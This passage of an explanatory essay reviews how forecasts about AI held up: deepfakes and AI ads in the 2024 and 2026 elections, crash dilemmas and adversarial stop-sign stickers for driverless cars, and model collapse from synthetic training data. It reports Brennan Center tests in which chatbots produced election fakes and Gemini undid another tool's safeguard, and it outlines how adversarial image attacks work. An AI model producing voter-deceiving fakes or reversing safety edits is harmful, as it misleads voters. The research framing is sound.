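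The weakest part of this reassurance is the assumption that few voters will talk to a chatbot about politics. In the eight-country survey, only 7 per cent of people used generative AI for political news. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) reports that by November 2026, one in five US voters surveyed by a political consultants' foundation planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot, and about two in five had already received election details through an AI search summary. Firms now advise candidates on how to influence chatbots' answers about them. Anyone who can shape those answers doesn't have to find an audience, because voters come to the chatbot with questions. This still isn't mass manipulation, since only 1 per cent of the US voters surveyed regarded AI as their most credible source, and an outside campaign cannot simply dictate the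 chatbot's reply. But the 2024 elections offer little evidence either way about this kind of influence.

### The 2026 midterms

In 2024, American campaigns spent almost nothing on advertisements made with AI. Two years later these were a regular part of the campaign. The Wesleyan Media Project, a group of political scientists that tracks US political advertising, published a rising count during 2026:

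| Date of count | AI advertisements identified | Estimated spending |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 election cycle | not given | $50,000 |
| May 2026 | 33 | about $20 million |
| Early September 2026 | 164 | just under $80 million |
| Mid-October 2026 | 220 | over $137 million |

*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gave a higher total nine days after the election. All of these figures are probably underestimates. Wesleyan Media Project's *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains that its staff looked for disclaimers, followed news reports and watched for AI images, so they will have missed advertisements in which the AI was hard to see. Of the advertisements in the September count, 69 per cent had no disclaimer about AI, 80 per cent were sponsored by Republican candidates and groups, and 11 per cent were sponsored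 by pro-Democratic sponsors.

The amounts are estimates of what it cost to show the advertisements, not to make them. The October figures average more than 600,000 dollars per advertisement. This fits Simon and Altay's claim about the bottleneck, because campaigns that could make a video for very little still had to pay to get it seen. The 137 million dollars is less than 1 per cent of the more than 15 billion dollars spent on the whole 2024 election cycle.

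Many of the advertisements were plainly jokes or fantasies. *Campaigns spent millions on AI in election advertising* (Amos, 2026) describes advertisements that showed Spencer Pratt, a candidate for mayor of Los Angeles, as Batman, and Steve Hilton, who ran for governor of California, as a gladiator in a crowded arena. Others came closer to the deepfakes that experts had warned about before the 2024 vote, which PolitiFact's *Not the AI election* describes as putting words into candidates' mouths. In 2026 a group called Citizens for Sanity published six AI advertisements mocking James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. PolitiFact found that they showed a lifelike Talarico at events that never took place. Another advertisement showed Abdul El-Sayed, a Democratic Senate candidate, laughing at a card that read "Death to America".

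These advertisements had known sponsors, unlike the anonymous fake in the 2024 scenario, and the Talarico ones ran long enough for him to answer them. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes a reply in which Talarico walked past television sets showing the attacks and denied them one by one. Another of his advertisements carried the label "Made by humans, not AI". His campaign evidently thought voters would hold the use of AI against his opponent.

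In commercial research, Greenwood (2026) reported in *Human-Made Ads Still Perform Better Than AI Spots, Study Finds* that consumers were more likely to prefer advertisements made by people. But preference is a poor guide to influence, because viewers could dislike an AI-made attack ad and still think slightly less of its target. Simon and Altay note that people rate messages they already agree with as more persuasive, so studies that ask for ratings find larger effects than studies that measure changes of opinion.

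Election results can't settle the matter either. Hilton lost, but a Republican would probably have lost in heavily Democratic California with any kind of advertising.

The Brennan Center, a US institute that works on voting rights, tested whether ordinary chatbots would help someone deceive voters. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the tests, which ran from February to August, with more in October. The researchers presented six chatbots with false claims about rigged machines and mass fraud, in the style of election deniers. All six rejected the claims, even under pressure, though they made some factual mistakes in their replies.

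Every tool the researchers tried produced convincing false pictures, video or sound, including a person stuffing ballots into a drop box and a government memo about millions of ineligible voters. Most of the chatbots then failed to recognise the fakes, even those they had made themselves. Some safeguards were easy to undo. A tool from the video company Runway replaced the ballots in one image with ordinary post, but Google's Gemini put them back when the researchers asked. By October, ChatGPT was responding to such requests with cartoons, but Gemini had stopped putting a visible watermark on its images.

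These tests show that tools for making election fakes were widely available, which makes it less likely that the elections were quiet because AI companies had made fakes hard to produce. The tests do not measure how many people used the tools or whether any voter believed the fakes.

### Could anyone have detected an effect?

Researchers could best test whether AI advertisements change votes by randomly showing some districts or households an AI advertisement and others a conventional one with the same message, then comparing turnout and vote choice. Comparing AI advertisements with no advertisement would not separate the effect of AI from the effect of advertising. Official records show who voted but not for whom, so researchers would also need surveys or results from small areas.

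Such a study needs about 39,000 people in each of two groups to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a one-point change in a candidate's vote share at the usual standard of statistical significance. Detecting a change of a tenth of a point takes a hundred times as many people, or nearly 4 million in each group. Yet a change that small can decide a close election. If 5 million people vote and the winner leads by just under 10,000, then 5,000 of the winner's supporters, or one voter in a thousand, could reverse the result by switching sides.

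An effect can therefore be too small for almost any study to detect but large enough to change who wins. Counting deepfakes does not solve this problem, because a count does not show which voters saw them or how those voters would otherwise have voted.

The forecast that deepfakes would hit elections like an "atomic bomb" was fairly clearly wrong. An effect that large would have left traces, such as a sudden shift in the polls after a fake appeared, or a losing candidate who could plausibly blame defeat on a particular recording. Researchers who looked for such traces in 2024 found none in the major elections they examined. It is much less certain that AI had no influence on any result, and the evidence for 2026 is still thin.

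Prevention may explain a little of the outcome. Sixteen US states passed laws on AI in elections before the 2024 vote, and that February OpenAI, Meta, Google, Microsoft and others signed an agreement to combat deceptive AI content, as The New Republic reported. The fine for the robocall may have discouraged imitators. But none of this stopped people from making simpler fakes without AI, which would have worked nearly as well for anyone determined to deceive voters. By 2026, at least 29 states had restricted or banned AI in campaign advertisements, according to FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common*, yet spending on AI ads still rose more than a thousandfold.

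### Fraud, sexual images and doubts about real footage

Deepfakes of politicians did harm people in 2024, though often through fraud rather than political deception. The four scams in WIRED's database used faked videos of politicians to take money from viewers. Kapoor and Narayanan set these aside because fraud works differently from political misinformation, and a more sophisticated video may be more convincing to a victim. They also list nonconsensual sexual images and images of child sexual abuse among the technology's real dangers. The supply and demand argument does not apply to such images, because a fake sexual image can humiliate the person in it even if every viewer knows it is fake.

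The harm closest to the original forecast is that people dismiss real evidence as fake, which is nearly the reverse of what was predicted. During the 2024 campaign, a claim went viral that photographs of a large crowd greeting Kamala Harris at her plane were AI fakes, because the crowd had no reflection in the side of the aircraft. The Atlantic Council (2024) explained that the plane stood at an angle to the crowd, thousands of people had been there, and journalists had taken their own photographs. Researchers use the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage a guilty politician can gain from such doubts.

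Warnings about deepfakes may have made it easier for politicians to dismiss real evidence as fake. Simon and Altay cite an analysis covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people are good at recognising false news but too sceptical of true news. Telling people for months to expect a flood of fakes could make them doubt true news even more. In a March 2026 poll by Marist University, 85 per cent of Americans expected AI content to spread misinformation about the midterms. By September, experts interviewed for *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* (Walker, 2026) were saying that voters might begin to doubt what was real. Nobody has measured how often politicians have escaped blame this way. The Harris photographs were easy to defend because so many people had seen the crowd, but few witnesses could confirm a secret recording of a politician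 in a private room.

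## Driverless cars: crash dilemmas and altered road signs

In the late 2010s, two predictions about how driverless cars would injure people became widely known. One was that cars would have to choose whom to kill when a crash was unavoidable. The other was that attackers would put stickers on road signs to make cars misread them.

### The crash dilemma

For *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (2015), Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan surveyed about 1,900 Americans online in six studies. In the first, 76 per cent said it would be more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. When the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian, approval averaged 23 per cent.

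Few people wanted to buy a car that minimised casualties. Participants imagined themselves and a relative inside, and rated how likely they were to buy the car on a scale up to 100. The median was 19, against 50 for a car that put its passengers first. The median likelihood of buying a driverless car fell from 59 to 21 if the government required such cars to minimise casualties. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that such a law might cause more deaths than it prevented, because it would delay a safer technology. This has hardly been tested, since Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company, runs its cars as taxis instead of selling them to passengers.

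Three years later, *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported results from a website that asked visitors what a driverless car should do. In one example, the car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills three elderly people who are crossing against the signal, and if it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy inside. Each session had 13 such dilemmas, which varied in nine ways, including the number of victims, their age, sex and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally.

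The site collected 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. More than two million people took part, according to PBS's *In a crash, should self-driving cars save passengers or pedestrians* (2018). The strongest preferences were for saving humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. This preference was weaker in a group of mostly Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a group that included Latin America and France. It also conflicts with Germany's 2017 guidelines, which reject any distinction by age. Visitors chose to take part, so they do not represent their countries.

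Neither paper forecast how often cars would face these choices. Bonnefon and colleagues admitted that their scenarios "appear unlikely", but argued that even improbable events would happen once millions of driverless cars were on the road. Awad and colleagues wrote that life-threatening dilemmas would "inevitably" emerge, though they called their frequency extremely hard to estimate. They thought people should agree on the rules beforehand, however rare the cases were.

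### Why cars seldom face it

A dilemma like those on the website can occur only if it is certain who will die, the car has no chance to brake, and there is still enough time to choose. Awad and colleagues conceded that this certainty was "technologically unrealistic". A real car's software estimates that a shape is probably a pedestrian, and it cannot determine whether hitting a barrier would kill the passengers.

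A car that has time to choose whom to hit can usually brake as well. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 miles per hour and its tyres let it slow down or turn at 7 metres per second squared, a typical figure for hard braking on a dry road. It needs about three quarters of a second and 10 metres of road to move two metres sideways. If it brakes over those 10 metres instead, it slows to about 14 miles per hour, a speed at which most pedestrians would survive, and it stops within 13 metres. If the pedestrian is much closer than 10 metres, the car can't swerve far enough to miss them. The dilemma is more realistic at 60 miles per hour, though fewer people walk on roads that fast. At that speed the car can swerve within 20 metres, but after braking over the same distance it would still be travelling at 47 miles per hour.

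The best defence of this research is that ordinary driving also spreads risk among people, even when nobody is certain to be hurt. Awad and colleagues made this point themselves, and Bonnefon and colleagues asked whether a car may steer into a wall to avoid a motorcyclist, given that its passenger is more likely than the motorcyclist to survive. In a milder case, a car that brakes for a pedestrian puts its own passengers at risk of being hit from behind. Metzger (2026), in *Self-driving Waymo involved in crash in Denver, police say not at fault*, reports that in August 2026 a human driver ran into the back of a Waymo that, according to the company, was yielding to a pedestrian.

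This defence seems right, and engineers do have to decide how cautious a car should be and for whose benefit. However, the surveys give them little help. Knowing that people would rather a car killed one person than ten doesn't help an engineer decide how much room to leave a cyclist when the extra room brings the car closer to oncoming traffic.

It is also too early to say that the dilemma will never matter. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 270 million miles without a driver. If a true dilemma arose once in a billion miles, the chance of seeing none in 270 million would be about 76 per cent. But Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so at that rate a fully driverless country would have about 3,000 dilemmas a year. Waymo has only around 4,000 cars, while Bonnefon and colleagues had millions in mind. For now, the dilemma looks like a real but minor problem that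 got far more attention than its effect on safety justified.

### Stickers on a stop sign

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered so that a computer labels it wrongly, often through changes that people hardly notice. A classifier is a program that uses an image's colour values to calculate a score for each possible label, then picks the label with the highest score. An attacker with a copy of the program can calculate whether raising or lowering each value would reduce the correct label's score, then shift each one slightly in that direction. An image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values, so if all matter equally, changing each by a hundredth of its range moves the score about as much as changing 30 of them by their full range.

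On a road, the attacker can change only the sign, and the car's camera captures it from changing distances and angles. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, therefore searched for a pattern that would fool the classifier on average across many photographs of a sign. They confined the pattern to patches that looked like graffiti and avoided colours that a printer could not reproduce.

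Black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a classifier label it as a 45 mile-per-hour speed limit sign in every laboratory image. When the researchers filmed the sign with a phone on a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour, the attack worked in 84.8 per cent of the video frames they checked.

But no car acted on these readings. Eykholt and colleagues had built the classifier themselves, designed the stickers with full access to it, and cropped each image to the sign by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the attack's success rate fell to about 70 per cent.

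Lu, Sibai and colleagues at the University of Illinois had already disputed the danger that July, in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017). They printed altered stop signs and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, one type of attack cut the detection rate to 45 per cent of the rate for unaltered prints, but at a metre and a half the figure was 96 per cent. They concluded that an approaching car would read most frames correctly. But distance was not a dependable defence, because one of their attacks on a classifier worked better from further away.

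In October the group (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) ran two widely used detectors on Eykholt and colleagues' original images and videos of the altered signs. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* reports that both detectors recognised the altered signs about as well as normal ones. A detector has to find the sign within a whole street scene before labelling it, and it never frames the sign in quite the same way twice, which probably disrupts the pattern.

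By December, three of the same researchers had fooled detectors themselves, but only with large, obvious changes (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017, *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*). They printed three patterns and stuck them to a real sign. Two worked only occasionally. The most extreme one worked better, possibly because the sign stood out poorly against a tree. Their confident claim in July about what was possible had been premature, but an attack that needs a garish sign is much less worrying than one that needs a few discreet stickers.

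### Tests on real cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered signs consistently fooled the sign reader of one commercial car in real driving. Wang, Xie and colleagues tested how far such results apply to other cars in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four car models from popular brands and drove them past altered stop and speed limit signs on the roof of a car park. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns using publicly available sign-recognition models, as a real attacker probably would.

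Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 never worked. The other two, both on the stop sign reader of the same car, worked in all three attempts. The overall success rate was 6.7 per cent, compared with the average of 51.6 per cent that the papers introducing the attacks had reported for transfers between research models. Most cars were much harder to fool than the research models, but a printed pattern could reliably make one car on sale miss a stop sign. The tests took place at 5 miles per hour on sunny afternoons, and the cars had human drivers, for whom the sign reader is only an aid.

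Wang and colleagues think that memory explains part of the difference. Three of the four cars kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after the researchers hid it, even when it had been visible for only one second. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work every time the car could detect the sign. If the car has ten independent chances to detect it, an attack that works 85 per cent of the time would hide the sign on only about 20 per cent of approaches. Real views of a sign are not independent, so the true figure would be higher. Memory makes fake signs more effective, because one mistaken detection is enough. With the same ten chances, a fake that works only 15 per cent of the time would succeed on about 80 per cent of approaches.

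Sign memory can't be the whole explanation, however. The one car without it resisted every attack, and the car on which two attacks worked had it.

### Why a working attack may have few users

Robotaxis have further protection. Waymo's cars drive only on roads the company has already mapped, according to Quartz (2026), so the software's map can include a stop sign before the camera sees it. The cars also carry radar and lidar, which measures distances with laser light. These sensors cannot read a sign, but they can detect crossing traffic after the camera has misread one. Tracking objects over many camera frames also helps, although *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that carefully designed patterns could still fool a system that tracked objects this way.

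The attacker also has little to gain. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) points out that someone has to alter every sign individually and that people can see the changes. Anyone who wants cars to run a stop sign can remove it or cover it with a bag, which needs no knowledge of machine learning and also works on human drivers. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco who wanted to stop robotaxis put traffic cones on the cars' bonnets.

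Researchers made all the altered signs described above, and it is uncertain whether anyone has used one against a car on a public road. A driver whose car missed a stop sign might never suspect a sticker, and the attacker could peel it off afterwards. The lack of a known wave of attacks is therefore better evidence against frequent crashes than against occasional mischief. Yan and Yin (2025) still call the threat a "huge risk" in *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving*. The weakness is real and a future attacker might exploit it, so the prediction could still come true.

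### The failures that did happen

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the software had detected her more than five seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. The employee who was supposed to supervise the car had been looking at a phone.

In October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month.

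The most persistent problem of 2025 and 2026 involved school buses. American drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends a stop sign from its side, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars sometimes slowed or stopped and then drove past. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one Austin case, the car moved off while a student was crossing.

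The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation in October 2025. Waymo said that it had finished installing a software fix by mid-November. A week later, an NHTSA official emailed the company to ask whether it had stopped driving while children were travelling to and from school, or planned to, as Austin's school district had requested (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). The NTSB began its own investigation in January 2026 (School Bus Fleet, 2026, *Waymo Scrutiny Intensifies as NTSB Launches Investigation*). That month NHTSA opened another investigation after a Waymo hit a child near a school in Santa Monica.

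In November 2026, NHTSA opened another inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the reported school bus incidents had happened after the fix. Waymo's recall filing listed no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The company also told St-Pierre (*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026) that it had received no school bus citation since March. That is encouraging, but violations lead to citations only if someone records and reports them.

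In other crashes, the driverless car has no decision to make. In Phoenix that same month, a speeding car hit one of two Waymos stopped at an intersection, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries.

### How safe the cars are

In September 2026, Waymo published a comparison of its cars with human drivers, covering its 270 million driverless miles in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes that injured anyone, 95 per cent fewer that caused serious injury or death, and 93 per cent fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians. The company estimates that it avoided 841 injury crashes, which implies that about 185 still happened, or one for every 1.5 million miles. These figures include crashes that were not the Waymo car's fault.

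An earlier Waymo analysis of 56.7 million miles found 96 per cent fewer injury crashes at intersections. Cars that often missed stop signs, because of stickers or for any other reason, would be unlikely to achieve that.

Waymo produced these numbers itself, although it also reports crashes to the federal government, and earlier versions of the research were peer reviewed. The company's comparison uses human crash rates on surface streets, so it is weak evidence about motorways, snow, unmapped country roads or other companies' cars. Deaths are also too rare to compare precisely. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would be expected to have only about three over the distance Waymo has covered.

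Crash statistics also miss dangerous behaviour that happens to hurt nobody. A Waymo that passes a stopped school bus without hitting a child adds nothing to the injury count. The cars can therefore be much safer than human drivers on average and still repeatedly break a basic traffic rule.

The crash dilemma and the altered sign are famous partly because they are interesting to think about, and vivid scenarios also tend to seem more likely than they are. There is more to debate in whether a car should save a child or three pensioners than in whether it should wait for a school bus. But real cars failed at things that both predictions took for granted. In the Moral Machine's scenarios, the car always recognises the people in front of it, but Uber's car never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian. People who worried about altered signs mostly asked whether a car could read a stop sign, but Waymo's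 cars often slowed or stopped for the school buses and then drove on while the signs were still out.

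## Models trained on their own output

Language models learn mostly from text from the web, and a growing part of that text comes from earlier language models. In 2023 researchers began to warn that each generation would therefore pick up its predecessors' errors and get worse, which they called model collapse. Like the crash dilemma, this prediction depended on conditions that seldom occur in practice.

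Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2023), in *The Curse of Recursion*, asked what would happen to future versions of GPT once language models had written much of the text online. They concluded that training on such text causes "irreversible defects", starting with the loss of rare content. Their revised version, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (*Nature*, 2024), attributed the defects to "indiscriminate use of model-generated content". The word "indiscriminate", which was not in the 2023 abstract, makes the claim much narrower. Neither version gave a date by which the defects would appear in future models.

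Journalists mostly left out the condition. On the day the *Nature* paper appeared, Gizmodo reported that AI models could turn original content into "irredeemable gibberish over just a few generations". *Position* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) quotes *Scientific American*, which wrote in 2023 that AI text "even in small quantities" eventually poisons a model, and *The Wall Street Journal*, which repeated a comparison with inbreeding. Science News' *Here's why turning to AI to train future AIs* was more careful, warning of a possible disaster if training on AI output went on unchecked but explaining that AI tools would not simply stop working.

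### What the experiment did

For the *Nature* paper, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a set of Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens (words or parts of words) and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block, which produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They then trained the next model on the artificial text, had it generate another dataset, and continued the chain for nine generations.

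The researchers measured quality by perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token of real text. The model trained on the real articles scored 34, meaning it was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely tokens. When the researchers kept none of the original articles, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. When they kept a random 10 per cent of them in every round, they found "only minor degradation of performance".

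The most quoted result is how two models continued an opening about medieval church towers. The first model wrote a muddled but relevant passage on architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

Generating the text with beam search probably made the decline steeper. Beam search keeps only a few of the most probable continuations at each step, so the artificial text lacked unusual wording from the start. When Shumailov and colleagues penalised repetition to test whether repeated phrases explained the result, the models did even worse. But the team never trained a language model from scratch, partly because of the carbon emissions, and the 2023 preprint described the fine-tuned models as showing "only early signs" of collapse.

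### Copying a bell curve

The mathematics is easiest to follow with a bell curve, which is completely described by its mean and its variance (the average squared distance from the mean). We draw M samples from the curve, estimate its mean and variance from them, and draw M new samples from the estimated curve. We then discard the old samples and repeat the process with the new ones.

The usual method, maximum likelihood, picks the mean and variance that make the observed samples most probable. Its variance estimate is on average slightly too small, because it measures distances from the samples' own mean, which always lies in the middle of them. Suppose the true mean is 0 and the two samples are 1 and 3. Their average squared distance from 0 is 5, but from their mean of 2 it is only 1. The difference of 4 is the squared distance between the true mean and the samples' mean.

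With M samples from a curve of variance σ², that missing amount averages σ²/M. The expected variance of the new curve is therefore σ² − σ²/M, or σ² × (1 − 1/M). Each later round multiplies it by the same factor:

| Samples per round | Expected variance left after 1 round | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90% | 35% | 0.003% |
| 100 | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% |

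Narrowing a curve reduces the share of rare values most. In the original curve, about 32 per cent of values lie more than one standard deviation from the mean, and about one in 370 lies more than three away. If the variance falls to 37 per cent of its original value and the mean stays the same, the shares beyond those same distances fall to about 10 per cent and roughly one in 1.4 million.

Words disappear in a similar way. If a word makes up one in a thousand words and the model writes only a thousand, there is a 37 per cent chance that the word never appears. A new model that only counts the words in that text will then give the missing word a probability of zero, so it can never come back. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) gives a formula for how long this takes. By that formula, a word that appeared once in the original data has about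 a one in six chance of surviving ten rounds of training, while a word that appeared 100 times is almost certain to survive.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes the bias and keeps the expected variance constant. The *Nature* theorem uses this unbiased estimate, and the curve still collapses because random errors multiply from round to round. If the variance rises by half in one round and falls by half in the next, 75 per cent of it is left. Nearly every chain therefore shrinks towards zero, while a few chains with enormous variance keep the average up. But Suresh and colleagues found that the number of rounds before collapse grows roughly in proportion to the number of samples, so a chain with a lot of data collapses very slowly.

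### What changes when the old data stay

The theorem is correct, but it assumes that each new dataset replaces the last one, whereas in practice the old data remain available. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compared replacing the old data with adding new data to them.

Their paper's proof uses linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d inputs. In each round, a model learns its weights from the data and then labels T examples for the next round, with random noise of variance σ² added to the labels. If the new labels replace the old ones, the error after n rounds is σ²d/(T − d − 1) × n, which grows without limit. If the new labels are added to the old ones, the factor n is replaced by 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n², which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, so the error stays bounded.

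The squares appear because round i supplies only a fraction 1/i of the data, and the error depends on the square of the noise it adds. With 10 inputs, 111 examples per round and noise of variance 1, the errors are:

| Rounds | Replace all data | Replace all data, with a larger synthetic set each round | Keep everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 10.00 | 0.52 | 0.16 |

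In the middle column, the error still grows without limit, though slowly, so a larger dataset is not enough by itself to stop the growth. In the last column, only 1 per cent of the data is real after 100 rounds, yet the error has almost stopped rising.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues also trained small language models, with between 9 million and 125 million parameters, from scratch on short children's stories. Replacing the stories with each model's output made the next model worse, and by the eighth round one model was writing non-words such as "possibilitant". When the output was added to the existing stories instead, error stayed the same or fell slightly. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so the experiment tests whether successive models drift from their starting data, not from human writing in particular.

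The bell curve also keeps most of its spread if the old samples stay in the training data. In *Collapse or Thrive?* (2024), Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that with 100 samples per round, the expected variance settles at about 98 per cent of its original value. To address the objection that no developer can keep training on an ever larger dataset, they also trained each model on a random selection of fixed size from the accumulated data. Error rose further than when models trained on all the data, but it usually levelled off.

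These reassuring papers share several authors, so they are not fully independent. However, a simulation in the 2023 preprint had a similar result. When Shumailov and colleagues fitted each new bell curve to all the data so far, the estimates became steadier over time, though they still drifted from the original.

### Harm from one per cent

In *Strong Model Collapse*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) were much gloomier, concluding that collapse can occur even if only 1 per cent of the training set is synthetic. They too studied linear regression, but trained a single model on a mixture of real and synthetic examples and examined what happens as the mixture grows.

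With plenty of data, the error is approximately σ²d/n + p²c², where d is the number of inputs, n is the number of examples, p is the synthetic share, and c² measures how far the synthetic labels depart from the truth. More data shrink only the first term. If σ² and c² are both 1, a synthetic share of 1 per cent leaves a permanent error of 0.0001, and a share of 50 per cent leaves 0.25. With 100 inputs, the 1 per cent share matters little until there are about a million examples, when the two terms are equal.

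In this paper, Dohmatob and colleagues use "collapse" to mean that extra data eventually stop helping. A model that has collapsed in this sense may still be excellent, with an error of 0.0001, for example. They use "synthetic" for any data whose distribution differs from the real one, so careless human labelling would do the same damage. They also trained versions of GPT-2 on machine-written stories and found that synthetic data slowed the improvement that usually comes with more text. They expected the improvement to stop eventually, but had not seen this happen.

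Both results can be true, because keeping the old data prevents a breakdown but doesn't make a model's unchecked output a good substitute for new information. In the regression example above, 100 rounds of accumulated output raised the error from 0.10 to 0.16, while the same amount of new real data would have cut it to about 0.001.

A third set of results concerns how the source of synthetic data affects collapse. The chain of models in the *Nature* paper had no steady source of information after the first round. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) analyses networks of models that learn from each other, and finds that a model can train on only synthetic data without collapsing, as long as the model supplying that data draws only on stable sources.

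### Eight meanings of one word

Schaeffer and colleagues read 28 papers on the subject and found eight definitions of model collapse. In some papers, the term means that error grows without limit. In others, it means that error rises at all, that variety disappears, or that models produce things that were never in the real data.

Researchers can look at the same graph and disagree about whether a model has collapsed. In one experiment on generated faces, a standard measure of error doubled by the fifth round of training and then levelled off. The researchers who ran it called this collapse because the error had risen, but Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered collapse avoided because the error had stopped rising. By the latter definition, even the language models in the 2023 preprint had not collapsed, since their error also levelled off.

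The disagreement continues. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still states that a small proportion of synthetic data can cause collapse, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a book on AI systems that act for their users, calls collapse the defining risk of training on a model's own output. The standard remedy is to keep real human data in the training mixture, close to what the critics recommend.

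### Synthetic data on purpose

The 2023 forecast was that machine-generated text would enter training data by accident. Developers now produce it for training deliberately, in very large amounts. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens of web text rephrased by a language model. Its makers start from existing web pages instead of sampling repeatedly from one instruction, and they mix the rephrased text with the original pages to guard against collapse. *NeMo Data Designer* (2026) presents Nvidia's general tool for this kind of work.

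Developers also filter their training data. Schaeffer and colleagues list better filtering and the better text written by newer models among the reasons training data has improved over time. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) cites research on two other remedies: verifying synthetic data before using it and detecting machine-written text.

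Verification breaks an assumption of the theorem, because it adds information that the model did not supply. Suppose a model solves 60 per cent of programming problems, and an automatic test accepts 95 per cent of its correct programs and 5 per cent of its wrong ones. About 97 per cent of the accepted programs will be correct, so the next model trains on better answers than the last one usually gave. This works well for code and mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Essays and historical writing are much harder to check, and any mistakes that a checker consistently misses will stay in the training data.

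As of December 2026, nobody has publicly documented collapse in a deployed model, and the leading models are far more capable than those of 2023. This is strong evidence against the forecast that models would end up producing gibberish, but weaker evidence against milder damage, because developers seldom publish what their training data contain and would probably not release a new model that turned out worse than the old one.

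### How much of the web machines have written

The forecast also depends on how much online text is machine-written, and there is no reliable figure for that. Schaeffer and colleagues cite Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who said in February 2024 that the company's systems were producing about 100 billion words a day, a thousandth of the words people produce.

The figure of a thousandth compares OpenAI's output with all the words people produce, not with the text on the web. It implies that humanity produces 100 trillion words a day, or about 12,500 per person, most of which must be speech. Many of OpenAI's words never left private conversations. The machine-written share of new web pages could still be far more than a thousandth, especially where people publish junk text for advertising money.

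The share of machine-written text is hard to measure directly. When such text is rare, most of what even a fairly accurate detector flags is human writing, a problem OpenAI had with GPT-2. Detectors also struggle with machine text that a person has edited. Schaeffer and colleagues expect the human share of the available data to keep falling, but leave open whether it will approach zero. The regression result allows it to approach zero without disaster, though some versions of the proof require that AI output not grow too fast.

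### Losses that an average can hide

The most plausible harm is a loss of variety. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained image models on celebrity faces and kept all the old data, the error still rose slowly. The generated faces still differed in major ways, such as gender, but details like glasses and accessories disappeared.

A model can get much worse on rare kinds of text with little change in its average score. Suppose 1 per cent of a model's test text is in a minority dialect, and the model's error on that dialect doubles. If the error was the same everywhere beforehand, the developer's overall average rises by only 1 per cent, even though speakers of the dialect would notice a much worse product. Shumailov and colleagues argued in *Nature* that rare events often matter most to marginalised groups.

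Schaeffer and colleagues consider the popular fear exaggerated, but even they expect models to lose some rare content, and they cannot tell how much or how quickly. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) finds that having a variety of models helps against knowledge collapse, the broader worry that the range of ideas in circulation will keep narrowing. The risk is therefore greater if most developers take their synthetic data from the same few systems. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites evidence that a model is more fragile when its training text comes from a few synthetic sources than from many.

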